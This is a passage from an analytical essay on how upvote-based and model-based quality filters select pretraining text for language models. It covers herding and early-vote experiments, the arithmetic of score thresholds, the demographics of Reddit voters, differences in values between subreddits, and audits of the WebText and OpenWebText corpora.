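Other developers soon reused the recipe, and several reused the classifier itself. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes trying OpenHermes and ELI5 as examples of good text and, as an alternative, the highest-scoring part of the developers' own dataset.

One complaint about the original filter was that it removed too much. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that removing 90% of the data leaves too little for very long training runs, such as that of Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 15 trillion tokens. They instead combined several classifiers and had a language model rephrase some of the text.

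*GneissWeb* (2025) describes a similar compromise, which keeps about 10 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Its developers used the DataComp-LM classifier unchanged and added one of their own. A page needs to pass only one classifier, and then at least one of two simpler checks, on readability and on how the text splits into tokens. A page that looks nothing like an ELI5 answer can therefore still get in, which weakens the votes' influence.

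The Allen Institute for AI adopted quality classifiers late. For *Dolma*, its developers followed earlier arguments against model-based quality filters and cleaned web pages with simple rules, such as rules about punctuation. To their surprise, these rules didn't change the proportions of text that an existing model rated as more or less like Wikipedia. Removing junk and selecting for a style seem to be largely separate, so adding a classifier to such rules introduces a new kind of selection.

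For Olmo 3, in late 2025, the institute trained a classifier. It kept OpenHermes and ELI5 as examples of good text and added UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. The developers sorted 9.7 billion web documents into 24 topics, ranked the documents within each topic by score and divided each ranking into 20 tiers. A document's tier determined how many copies of it went into the training data. In one example they give, the bottom 40% of documents are left out and the top 5% appear seven times, the most they allowed.

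Because pages are ranked within each topic and a separate procedure sets each topic's share of the corpus, the classifier can't change how much of the corpus is about politics. It does affect which political pages the model trains on seven times and which it never trains on. If one side's pages landed mostly in the top tier and the other side's in a tier with single copies, the first side would get up to seven times the weight per page.

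The approach is still in use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes repeating the best pages more often, as Olmo 3 did, and uses the DataComp-LM classifier as its baseline. Its developers' own classifier made training 1.35 times as efficient on general web text.

### Filters graded by a language model

Developers can also use a language model instead of voters to decide which pages are good. One such method, AskLLM, originally had a model judge whether a document was informative, well formatted and free of "harmful, racist, sexist, etc. content". *DataComp-LM* tested the method with an assistant from Mistral, using a prompt that asked whether the text was well structured, offered useful facts, taught tasks such as writing letters or poems, and was free from harmful content. Each page's score was the probability that the assistant would answer "yes".

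Votes reflect unwritten value judgements. A prompt like this makes some of them explicit, but it leaves the definition of "harmful" to the model. One model could therefore reject a frank page about drug use or a war crime that another would accept.

In a small-scale comparison, AskLLM scored 28.6 on the 22 tests, compared with 30.2 for the classifier built on OpenHermes and ELI5 and 27.5 with neither. AskLLM also takes a lot of compute because a large model has to process every page, so developers often have the model grade a sample and then train a small classifier on the grades.

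To train the second classifier in *GneissWeb*, the developers had Mixtral, a Mistral model, grade 600,000 web pages from 1 to 5 for educational value. They took 200,000 bad examples from the pages graded 1 or 2. Of the 200,000 good examples, only 10,000 were pages graded 4 or 5. The other 190,000 were textbooks, blog posts, stories and similar texts written by a smaller version of Mixtral. So the classifier learned mainly to tell a language model's prose from web pages that a language model had given low grades.

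This replaces the voters' taste with the model's, and the graders in these examples had already been through post-training. If a grader gives higher scores to text that sounds like an assistant, the next base model may sound like one before its own post-training starts. That would also make it harder to trace a value prior back to votes, since half of the DataComp-LM reference set and three of the four sources for Olmo 3 contain text from language models.

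*DataComp-LM* and *GneissWeb* compare these filters by how well the resulting models do on tests, which reveals little about the opinions or dialects the filters favour. The evidence of slant is better for older automatic filters. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that ratings from the Perspective API, a widely used hate speech detector, matched the attitudes of conservative, white, female annotators, who tended to see African American dialects as more toxic. They also cite research showing that filters based on lists of bad words remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. Neither tool uses votes, but a page written in dialect may have to get through filters like these as well as a quality classifier.

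## Herding and early votes: how much of a score is chance

People vote one after another, and on Reddit they can usually see the score so far, so early votes can influence later ones. Two comments that readers would like equally well can therefore end with very different scores, depending on who happened to see them first. This makes the score a less reliable measure of how much readers liked a text, which is what filters with vote thresholds or top-answer rules use it for.

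### Two feedback loops

Visible scores cause herding, in which voters follow earlier votes instead of judging independently. For example, someone may read a comment more generously if it shows 40 points than if it shows 0.

Reddit and similar sites rank items by score, so high-scoring items appear near the top of the page, where more people can read them and vote. This ranking would affect votes even if the sites hid every score, because people don't upvote posts they haven't seen.

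Reddit's ranking formula gave the earliest votes by far the most weight. According to Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Reddit sorted the posts in each subreddit by

$$\log(u - d) - \frac{\text{age}}{750}$$

where $u$ is the number of upvotes, $d$ is the number of downvotes and age is in minutes. With logarithms to base 10, an upvote that takes a post from 1 point to 2 lifts it as much as being 3 hours and 46 minutes newer would. An upvote that takes it from 100 to 101 is worth about 3 minutes.

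Stoddard also measured how much a good position adds to an article's upvotes on Hacker News, a technology news site that works much like Reddit. He compared articles that entered the main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes, within 30 minutes of submission. Whether such an article landed on the first or second page depended mostly on which other articles were in the ranking at the time. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second.

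Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, compared the effects of visible votes and a story's position in the list. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look through 100 science stories and recommend the interesting ones. Some participants saw how many earlier participants had recommended each story, and others didn't. People recommended 50% of the stories they opened when the counts were hidden and 66% when they were visible. Comparing the figures story by story showed the same difference, so the increase wasn't just due to people with visible counts opening better stories.

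After adjusting for position and appeal, stories with vote counts in the top quarter of the range got about twice as many votes as those in the bottom quarter. Position mattered more, with the best-placed quarter of the list getting about four times as much attention as the worst-placed quarter. If Reddit users behave similarly, ranking posts by score probably distorts scores more than displaying the scores does. But these were science stories, and people may react differently to other people's votes on posts about abortion or immigration.

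On a live site, the two loops operate together. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) upvoted new questions at random on Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, and analysed 22,856 questions. Among those that nobody had answered yet, an upvote raised the chance of getting an answer by 7.9 percentage points. Upvoted questions also got about 12 more views than the others, which averaged 75, and about 0.2 more votes, apparently not counting the experimenters' own. A second upvote made no measurable difference.

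The upvote also affected the person who asked. Within four weeks, 18.4% of the upvoted users had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3% of the rest. So early luck can influence who keeps writing the text that developers later collect, whether or not they filter it by votes.

### What one random vote does

A comment that gets early upvotes may simply be a good comment. To separate luck from merit, researchers have to assign early votes at random. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), using 101,281 comments on an unnamed news site over five months. Some comments got an upvote as soon as they appeared, some got a downvote and the rest got neither.

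The next person to view an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and upvoted comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. Downvoted comments attracted more downvotes, but they also attracted extra upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair vote, and in the long run the two effects cancelled out.

Taylor's own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the same groups of users gave a larger share of upvotes when they saw a better rating, which suggests that the rating changed their opinion of the comment. It reports little evidence that an early upvote only drew in people who upvote everything.

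The effect also depended on the subject. MIT News reports that upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, culture and society, and business, but not on those about economics, IT, fun or general news.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments on Reddit itself. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked the newest post on the site and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing. It waited for a random time of up to an hour before voting. Four days later it recorded the score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. A separate program did the same for new comments on posts that were rising quickly. The experiments covered 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, and changed the average final scores as follows:

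| | Random upvote | Random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Comments | no significant change | −37.4% |

A few very high-scoring posts strongly influence these averages. Most posts finished with 2 points or fewer, but an early upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. Delaying the vote by up to an hour made little difference to its effect on posts but weakened its effect on comments.

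The comment results deserve less confidence than the post results. Each treatment was supposed to be equally likely, yet the final data contain 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted ones and 28,952 that got no vote. Chance would almost never produce gaps that large, and the three groups of posts are almost equal in size. Perhaps some comments disappeared before the recount. If the experimental votes affected which ones disappeared, the comment groups are no longer comparable.

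An early upvote could raise later scores on both sites, but the experiments had different results for which items benefited and for what downvotes did. Several differences between the sites could explain this. Muchnik and colleagues' site listed comments by time, so a downvoted comment stayed where people could see it and correct the vote. Its users could also mark each other as friends or enemies, and a friend might counter a downvote. Reddit sorts by score and has hardly any friendships. By default it showed only the top 200 comments in a thread, so a single downvote could push a comment out of sight before anyone could correct it. Glenski and Weninger think this is probably why downvotes lowered later scores so much.

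Upvotes may have had little effect on Reddit comments because those in the experiment were already easy to see. A comment's visibility also depends on the comment it replies to, which the extra vote didn't affect. Posts compete in a single list, where one vote can move them directly. These explanations are plausible, but the sites differ in so many ways that the experiments can't show which difference matters most.

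### How far quality limits luck

A vote score is useful for choosing text only if it reflects more than luck. The Music Lab experiments are the best-known test of how much merit affects popularity. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they wanted.

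Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Their downloads measured how appealing each song was without influence from others. The researchers randomly divided the remaining participants among eight separate "worlds", where people could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so if popularity depended only on appeal, the worlds should have produced nearly the same charts.

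The gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and a song's success varied from world to world. Results were more unequal and less predictable in the experiment that listed songs by number of downloads than in the one that arranged them randomly. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, and luck most affected the ranks of the songs in between.

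Salganik and Watts, in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), later showed 12,207 participants false download counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Quality seems to matter somewhat more on Reddit and Hacker News than in the Music Lab experiment. Stoddard used vote changes over ten-minute intervals to estimate how each item would have scored if the same number of people had seen every item. The rank correlation between this estimate and the actual score (1 is a perfect match) was 0.80 on Hacker News. On Reddit it ranged from 0.54 in `r/worldnews` to 0.75 in `r/todayilearned`. Few mediocre items became big hits. The correlation for the Music Lab songs was 0.57.

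These correlations probably look stronger than they are, because Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that make up the score. He could also only include items that had received a reasonable amount of attention. The median Reddit post in his data had 38 votes, while he cites an estimate that over half of all links on Reddit get at most one upvote. "Quality" here also means appeal to the people who vote in a given subreddit, not accuracy, so an article could rate highly on this measure because it flatters its readers.

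Even links that later become popular can fail at first. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, cites Gilbert's finding that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them.

Herding doesn't necessarily make votes a worse measure of appeal. In one of Hogg and Lerman's arrangements, which moved a story to the top whenever someone voted for it, the correlation between votes and appeal was 0.77 when vote counts were hidden and 0.79 when they were visible. People who saw the counts also finished about 20% faster.

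### What a low threshold does with luck

Stoddard's correlations describe items with dozens of votes, but a developer who uses a threshold of 3 is mostly sorting items with very few. A new Reddit post starts at 1 point because Reddit adds the author's own upvote. To reach 3, it needs two more upvotes than downvotes from other users.

Suppose three other people vote on a post, and each upvotes it with a probability of 0.6. Two upvotes and a downvote would leave its score at 2, below the cutoff, so all three votes have to be upvotes. The probability of that is $0.6^3$, or 21.6%.

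Now suppose someone gives the same post an extra upvote before these three people arrive. The post then starts at 2, and two upvotes out of three are enough:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

One vote triples the chance of getting into the corpus, from 21.6% to 64.8%, even though the later voters behave as before. If they also herd, so that each now upvotes with a probability of 0.7, the chance rises to 78.4%.

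The jump is this big partly because three is an odd number. If four people voted later, the post would need at least three upvotes from them with or without the early one, so its chance would stay at 47.5%. Real posts get varying numbers of votes. If half of them got three later votes and half got four, an early upvote would raise the overall chance from 35% to 56%.

Typical Reddit posts are this close to the threshold. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the post experiment, gives a median final score of 2. A random upvote didn't change this median once the researchers had subtracted their own vote, but anyone collecting the posts from Reddit at the time would have counted that vote and seen a median of 3. So one vote from a computer program was enough to raise the typical post to WebText's threshold. A random downvote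 lowered the median to 1, even with the experimental vote excluded.

The displayed score may also be slightly wrong. Glenski and Weninger note that Reddit replaced its vote totals in July 2014 with a points system that is only roughly accurate. An error of one point hardly matters for a post with 500 points, but it can change whether a post passes a threshold of 3.

Resubmission gives a page more chances. In the example without an early upvote, a link submitted three times has a 52% chance of reaching 3 points at least once, compared with 21.6% for a link submitted once. This helps correct the mistakes that Gilbert found, but it helps pages that are already popular elsewhere more than others. Stoddard found that people had submitted YouTube videos with over a million views to `r/videos` 3.6 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for all videos. OpenWebText2 increases this advantage by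 adding up the scores of all posts that link to a page.

### What picking the top answer does with luck

DataComp-LM took the highest-scoring answer in each ELI5 thread. A developer who does this is usually choosing among answers with more votes, so one stray vote matters less by itself, but herding has had more time to amplify its effect.

In an extreme form of herding, each new upvote would go to one of two equally good answers with a probability proportional to that answer's current score. If one answer started with 2 points and the other with 1, the first would be ahead after 1,000 more votes about 75% of the time. Without herding, when each vote is equally likely to go to either answer, the same head start would leave it ahead only 51% of the time. Real herding is weaker but works in the same direction, and collecting more votes doesn't necessarily remove the effect of the earliest ones.

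Early answers also get a head start. An answer posted within minutes may have few competitors, while one that takes an afternoon to write appears below answers that already have points. Choosing top answers therefore probably favours people who write quickly, and perhaps those who already have an opinion on the subject, over people who check their facts first.

### Noise and slant

Luck affects a model's values only if it favours some opinions over others. If early votes fall equally often on view A and view B, they add noise to the filter but don't bias it towards either view.

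Noise can reduce an existing slant. Suppose that voters' actual preferences would produce a 60/40 split, with pass rates of 30% for view A and 20% for view B. If half of all documents are instead selected at random, with a 25% pass rate for either view, the overall pass rates become 27.5% and 22.5%, and the split narrows to 55/45. The developer loses some good text to this randomness, but it also weakens the voters' influence on the balance of opinion.

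Some imbalance can remain by chance on subjects that come up rarely. If a filter keeps 100 documents at random from a pool split evenly between two views, each view's share will typically be about 5 percentage points away from half. With 10,000 documents, the typical difference is half a point.

Herding adds slant when it is stronger for one view than for the other. Suppose voters like views A and B equally and upvote a post for either with a probability of 0.5. With three votes, a post for either view has a 12.5% chance of reaching 3 points. Now suppose a first upvote raises the next two voters' probability of upvoting to 0.6 for posts for A, but has no effect for posts for B. The chance for A rises to 18%, and a pool that was evenly split before filtering becomes 59% A and 41% B.

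Muchnik and colleagues' results show that herding depends on the topic, at least on one site. This could change how much text about each topic passes a filter. Early votes had lasting effects on scores in politics and in culture and society, where a model's values matter a good deal. But the results don't show that herding favours one side of a political argument. That would happen only if early upvotes attracted more upvotes for one side than for the other, or if the early voters leaned that way.

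The pattern may not hold elsewhere. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, estimated how strongly earlier votes and an answer's position influenced voters in 120 Stack Exchange communities. Voters in the politics and philosophy communities followed earlier votes relatively little, but an answer's position influenced them strongly. In several mathematical communities, voters followed earlier votes closely. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that mathematical answers can be proved right, so voters there may agree partly because they recognise the same correct answer.

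Luck can also affect a whole community at once. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) ran experiments on 4,581 participants in several separate worlds, like those in Music Lab, but with opinions instead of songs. Republicans and Democrats disagreed much more when they could influence each other than when they couldn't. But the party that supported a position in one world could be the one that opposed it in another.

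If something similar happens in subreddits, it matters more than luck with individual posts, which averages out over millions of posts. If a large subreddit happens to settle on a view early in its history, and its members then upvote posts that agree with it, the same accident affects thousands of posts in the same direction. Developers can't average this accident out because they have data from only one history of Reddit.

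The experiments give strong evidence that scores are noisy and some evidence of herding that varies by topic. They don't show that herding favours one opinion over its opposite. However, Muchnik and colleagues found that the effect depended on whether people were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies, and political allies might treat each other similarly. Testing this would take another random-vote experiment, with the comments sorted by the view they express.

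### Correcting for early votes

Developers can remove some of this distortion. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments, each marked to show which comment users preferred. Its makers counted a comment as preferred only if it had a higher score than the other comment and had also appeared later. If a comment from three o'clock has 15 points and one from noon has 10, the later one won despite having had less time to collect votes. If the noon comment has more points, its lead may come just from the extra exposure, and the pair is left out. (One line in the dataset's description states this rule the wrong way round, but the rest of the description makes it clear.)

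The rule deals with the head start from posting early, but not with herding. A later comment can still win because its first two readers happened to like it and others followed. The dataset's makers acknowledge this and warn that people voting independently might have chosen differently. The rule also discards every pair in which the earlier comment won on merit. And since it compares two comments, a developer can't use it to judge whether a single post with 3 points deserved them.

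The dataset also shows that scores depend partly on the text itself. A language model trained on it could pick the winning comment in 72% to 73% of new pairs without seeing the votes. If the results were pure luck, it would have been right about half the time. The model might be picking up length or a confident tone rather than helpfulness.

Another correction, which Reddit uses for its "best" ordering of comments, takes account of how few votes an item has. Instead of subtracting downvotes from upvotes, it asks how low the true share of upvotes could plausibly be. If $p$ is the observed share of upvotes among $n$ votes, the lower end of the plausible range is

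$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ determines how cautious the estimate is. With $z = 1.96$, the usual choice for a 95% range, a comment with 8 upvotes and no downvotes gets 0.68. One with 508 upvotes and 500 downvotes gets 0.47, although both have a net score of 8. A comment with a single upvote gets only 0.21, so one lucky vote can't take it to the top.

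But the formula treats every vote as separate evidence. If 50 people upvoted a comment because they saw that 10 others had, the formula counts 60 independent judgements. It also can't help a good comment that nobody has seen.

Liu and colleagues try to correct for both position and herding. Their model estimates the probability of an upvote from an answer's underlying quality, its length relative to the other answers, its position and the share of its earlier votes that were upvotes. They then calculate how the answer would have done in a standard position with its earlier votes evenly split. In effect, an upvote counts for more if the answer was far down the page or if earlier voters disliked it.

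Liu and colleagues checked the results against GPT-4o's ratings of how helpful each answer was. In the politics community, the correction raised the vote order's rank correlation with those ratings from 0.08 to 0.26. By this measure, the corrected order beat both the ordinary one and an earlier correction method in 75% of the 120 communities. GPT-4o's ratings have their own biases, so a closer match with them doesn't prove that the corrected order is fairer. Liu and colleagues also compared the orders with the tone of the comments under each answer, and in the politics community the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.17.

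This method requires knowing the order of the votes and where each answer stood when each vote arrived. WebText's and Dolma's filters used only a score, which doesn't contain that information.

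## Who casts the votes, and which communities the filter admits

A vote score depends partly on chance and partly on what the voters like, and Reddit's voters aren't representative of any country's population.

### Who uses Reddit

WebText contains links from up to December 2017. The closest survey is from early that previous year, when Barthel, Stocking and colleagues (2016), in *Nearly Eight-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*, found that 4% of American adults used Reddit. The newest detailed figures, from August 2025, are in Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025) and cover only people who regularly get news on the site. The 2016 survey also reported on news users separately, so the two can be compared roughly:

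| | US adults, 2016 survey | All Reddit users, 2016 | Reddit news users, 2016 | Regular Reddit news users, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49% | 67% | 71% | 67% |
| Aged 18–29 | 22% | 64% | 59% | 39% |
| Aged 30–49 | 34% | 29% | 33% | 46% |
| Aged 50 or over | 44% | 7% | 7% | 15% |
| College degree | 28% | 42% | 48% | 41% |
| Liberal | 24% | 43% | 47% | – |
| Conservative | 35% | 19% | 13% | – |
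| Democrat or leaning Democratic | – | – | – | 63% |
| Republican or leaning Republican | – | – | – | 34% |

The people whose votes selected WebText's pages were therefore probably young, male and more liberal than the country. Gururangan and colleagues give a slightly different profile, in which 71% are male, 59% are aged 18 to 29, and 43% are liberal and 19% conservative. Their figures for sex and age describe Reddit's news users, while their political figures describe all its users. This makes little difference because the 2016 survey included only 288 Reddit users, so sampling error alone could move most of these percentages by five or six points.

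Reddit has since become much more popular. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that 26% of American adults used it in 2025, up from 18% in 2021, although a switch from phone interviews to mostly web and paper questionnaires makes the comparison less certain. About four in ten college graduates used Reddit, compared with 15% of people with no education beyond high school. Men, adults under 30 and Democrats were still more likely than other people to use it. But people who got news on Reddit were older than in 2016, so a developer collecting votes today would get the opinions of a somewhat different group from the one that voted on WebText's links.

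These surveys cover only adults in the United States. Teenagers and people in other countries also vote on Reddit, and their votes count just as much towards a threshold.

### Users and voters

Many people read Reddit without ever voting, and someone who votes a hundred times a day has a hundred times the influence of someone who votes once. Reddit shows scores but not who voted, so the evidence on commenting is much better than on voting.

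Commenting is very uneven. Barthel and colleagues collected more than 350,000 comments that named a presidential candidate, from May, June and September 2015. About 100,000 people wrote them. Of these, 60% wrote only one such comment and 25% wrote three or more, which leaves 15% who wrote two. People with one or two comments therefore wrote about 90,000 in total, and the other quarter wrote the remaining 260,000, or roughly three quarters of the comments.

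Voting takes less effort than writing, so the split might be more even for votes. It might also be less even, since a keen user can vote on hundreds of posts in an evening. Either way, a survey of users could give the wrong impression of the voters, because it doesn't show how often each group voted. If liberals, moderates and conservatives voted equally often in 2016, liberals cast 43% of the votes and conservatives cast 19%. If conservatives voted twice as often as everyone else, they cast 32% and liberals cast 36%. If liberals voted twice as often as everyone else, they cast 60% and conservatives cast 13%.

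### One threshold, thousands of electorates

Reddit users vote within separate subreddits, so vote filtering is not the single poll that critics sometimes describe, in which Reddit's young, liberal majority decides what goes into a model's training data. Barthel and colleagues counted nearly 84,000 subreddits with at least one comment during the three months they studied. OpenAI applied the same threshold of 3 to links from all subreddits, apart from those on a blocklist.

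A new post needs only two more upvotes than downvotes to pass. Those votes will mostly come from hunters in a small hunting subreddit and from vegans in a vegan one. Both groups' favourite links can end up in the corpus, even if most Reddit users would have downvoted one of them.

An extreme example shows how much this matters. Suppose 80% of a site's users hold view A and 20% hold view B, and the links they post split the same way. Users upvote every link for their own view and downvote every link for the other. Three people vote on each link, so it reaches 3 points only if all three upvote it.

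If everyone votes in one place, a link for A passes with a probability of $0.8^3$, or 51.2%, and a link for B with a probability of $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. View B gets 0.4% of the links that pass. If the two groups instead have separate subreddits and never visit each other's, every link passes and B keeps its 20% share.

A subreddit's share of a vote-filtered corpus depends on how many items its members post and what fraction of those items pass the vote filter. Membership size matters only through its effect on these two numbers. A small subreddit whose members post often and upvote freely can contribute more than a large one whose members mostly read.

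Very small communities do lose out, because a link that gets a single upvote has 2 points and fails, however much that one reader liked it. The separate-subreddits example also doesn't fit the site's biggest forums, where people with different views vote on the same posts. Gururangan and colleagues found that OpenWebText's most common sites tend to appear in some of the busiest subreddits, such as `r/politics`, `r/worldnews` and `r/news`. A majority can outvote a minority there, so the real filter falls somewhere between the two extremes.

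The number of items also varies widely between communities. Reddit users wrote more than 165 million comments in the three months that Barthel and colleagues studied, about 18% of them in ten subreddits. `r/AskReddit`, a general question-and-answer forum, had 12.4 million. A forum for the video game League of Legends had 3.2 million, nearly twice as many as `r/news`. Less than 1% of all comments named a presidential candidate. These counts are from before any filtering, but a corpus of Reddit comments would probably contain a lot more about games and sport than about elections.

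### How much the communities' values differ

If every subreddit had similar values, it wouldn't matter much whose members had voted. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora et al., 2024) compared 11,616 subreddits using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which divides human values into ten types. These include tradition (respect for cultural or religious customs), conformity (restraint from actions that might upset people or violate social norms) and self-direction (independent thought and action).

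The researchers used posts and comments from January to August 2022 that had at least ten words and ten upvotes. They chose these thresholds to remove low-quality text, but the filter also makes their data a fairly good model of a vote-filtered corpus, since each community's own voters liked the text that remained.

One classifier was trained to estimate whether a text expressed each value, and another to rate whether the text was for or against it, on a scale from −1 to 1. The results were averaged over at most 1,000 texts per subreddit.

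`r/Vegan` and `r/AbolishTheMonarchy` were strongly negative about conformity. Support for tradition was higher in the subreddits of conservative American states. `r/AskAPriest` and `r/atheism` were among the subreddits where tradition came up most. A sitewide threshold can admit popular comments from both, though their members probably upvote different things about religion.

The classifiers were only moderately accurate. Borenstein and colleagues had people rank Reddit texts by how much each one related to a value, and the classifier's rankings correlated at 0.51 with the average human ranking. The people's rankings correlated at 0.63 with each other, so the task is hard for humans too. The classifier for attitudes had an F1 score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

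Some results also seem to reflect a subreddit's topic more than its values. `r/migraine` scored as negative about hedonism, which Schwartz defined as pleasure and gratification for oneself. Its members were presumably describing pain, and probably don't disapprove of pleasure. I put more weight on the broad finding that communities differ a lot than on any single subreddit's score.

Because the researchers took at most 1,000 texts from any subreddit, their data show the range of values on Reddit but not the mix of values a developer would get. Dolma's rules set no such limit, so a subreddit with a million long, popular comments can contribute a thousand times as much text as one with a thousand.

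### Links from banned communities

Reddit eventually rejected the norms of some of its communities. It banned some of these communities and quarantined others, which people need special access to see. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) checked how many pages in OpenWebText and WebText had appeared in banned or quarantined communities.

Gehman and colleagues confirm that OpenWebText's makers used a threshold of 3. The corpus includes each page's address, which the team looked up in an archive of Reddit posts. They found at least 212,000 documents, about 3% of the corpus, that someone had shared on a banned or quarantined subreddit.

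WebText doesn't include web addresses, so the team had to look for documents that were nearly identical in the two corpora. They split each document into overlapping strings of five characters and compared the sets of strings. At least 2.3 million WebText documents, about 29% of the total, had a match. Of these, at least 63,000 had been shared on banned or quarantined subreddits. GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 documents that people had shared on `r/The_Donald`, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 from `r/WhiteRights`.

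These are minimum figures. If the other 71% of WebText had the same proportion of such pages, the total would be around 220,000 rather than 63,000. That is a rough guess, since the matched documents may not be typical.

The 40,000 documents illustrate why surveys of users are a poor guide to a corpus. In the 2015 data, only 212 of the 350,000 comments about candidates were in a subreddit devoted to Trump. In early 2016, just 19% of American Reddit users called themselves conservative. Yet by the end of 2017, members of one very active pro-Trump community had shared tens of thousands of the pages later used to train GPT-2.

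However, the audit doesn't show that these communities' votes got the pages into the corpus. A newspaper article with 500 points on `r/news` and 1 point on `r/The_Donald` would still count towards the 40,000. To find out how many pages a banned community was responsible for, someone would have to count those that reached 3 points there and nowhere else. For OpenWebText this should be possible with an archive that includes scores.

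OpenAI had also tried to keep out some of this material with a blocklist of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits. A blocklist can only include communities that its makers already object to, and Reddit didn't quarantine `r/The_Donald` until 2019. A page shared on a blocked subreddit could presumably still get in through another subreddit.

### Unreliable and toxic pages

Gehman and colleagues also compared the sites with existing ratings of factual reliability. They report that at least 12% of the rated news documents found in both corpora came from sites with low or mixed reliability, a total of 272,000 documents. But 272,000 is about 12% of all 2.3 million shared documents, so if many of those had no rating, the percentage among rated news documents must be higher.

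Less reliable sites tended to have a larger proportion of toxic documents, with a correlation of −0.35 between reliability and toxicity. The team counted a document as toxic if the Perspective API gave it a toxicity score of at least 0.5. In OpenWebText, 2.1% of documents were toxic, compared with 4.3% in WebText, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist for WebText. OpenWebText had the higher rate on some of the API's other measures. For example, 5.5% of its documents contained attacks on people's identity, compared with 5.0% in WebText.

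These figures don't show whether Reddit voting raised or lowered the amount of toxic text, because they include no links that scored below 3. Gehman and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of online content is abusive. By that estimate, OpenWebText would be ordinary and WebText somewhat worse than usual. They also tested 100,000 sentences from the novels used to train GPT-1, OpenAI's earlier model, and found that 9.1% were toxic, though Reddit users hadn't voted on those novels. Rates for single sentences and whole documents aren't directly comparable, but the result shows that a corpus can contain a lot of toxic text without being selected by Reddit votes.

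### The dominance of large sites

Most of OpenWebText comes from much more conventional places. Gururangan and colleagues found 311,000 web domains in it, and 1% of them supplied 75% of the documents. Those roughly 3,100 domains average over 1,900 documents each, while the other 308,000 average six or seven.

The BBC comes first with 116,000 documents, followed by the Guardian with 115,000, the Washington Post with 89,000 and the New York Times with 88,000. Reuters, HuffPost, CNN, Canada's CBC and the Daily Mail are also in the top ten. The BBC and the Guardian together have more documents in the corpus than the audit found from all the banned and quarantined subreddits. (Some documents could be in both groups, since people in a banned subreddit can link to the BBC.)

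Gururangan and colleagues describe mainstream news as the overwhelming majority of the corpus, but their figures for individual sites don't quite establish this. The ten biggest domains supply only about 10% of the documents, and the most common sites also include sports sites, technology news, and blogging platforms such as Tumblr and Medium. The 75% figure shows that a few thousand sites dominate, but not that they are all newspapers.

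This concentration probably reduces the differences in what communities contribute. A socialist subreddit and a conservative one might both link to the same New York Times article, one because its members agree with it and the other to mock it. WebText gets the same article either way, so two communities with opposite values can add quite similar text.

The people who wrote that text were also unrepresentative. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2018 figures showing that racial minorities made up 37% of the American population but only 17% of newsroom staff and 13% of newsroom leaders. Even if Reddit's voters had been representative, they would still have been choosing largely from what journalists had written.

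### From the voters' politics to the pages' politics

Gehman and colleagues argue that choosing pages by their popularity on Reddit biases whose language and perspectives a model learns from, and they note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. The bias plausibly affects which subjects the pages cover. Only 1% of American Reddit users in 2016 were 65 or over, compared with 19% of American adults, so few users had a personal reason to post or upvote an article about retirement homes. Young, educated men probably also shared a lot of links about technology, games and sport. But none of the surveys tested these predictions against the corpus.

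The step from voters' politics to pages' politics is weaker. Leaving out moderates, 69% of the remaining Reddit users in 2016 were liberal. For 69% of the political pages to be liberal too, people would have to vote equally often and only ever upvote pages from their own side. Suppose instead that liberals and conservatives each give 60% of their political upvotes to their own side's pages and 40% to the other side's, perhaps because a story is surprising or well reported. Liberal pages then get

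$$0.69 \times 0.6 + 0.31 \times 0.4 = 0.54$$

or 54% of the upvotes. Much of the voters' lean has disappeared, and this still assumes that every page takes a side. A report on an earthquake or a football match has no obvious politics, whoever upvotes it.

A low threshold weakens the link further, because points above 3 have no effect. If a liberal page gets 3,000 points and a conservative page gets 5, WebText includes each once.

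Demographics are probably more informative about Dolma's Reddit portion, where the training text is the users' own posts and comments. The people who write and vote on this text often belong to the same subreddit, and a comment is more likely than a news report to give its writer's opinion. An unusual group of users can therefore influence the corpus both by what they write and by what they upvote.

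## Which opinions, tones and moral framings win votes

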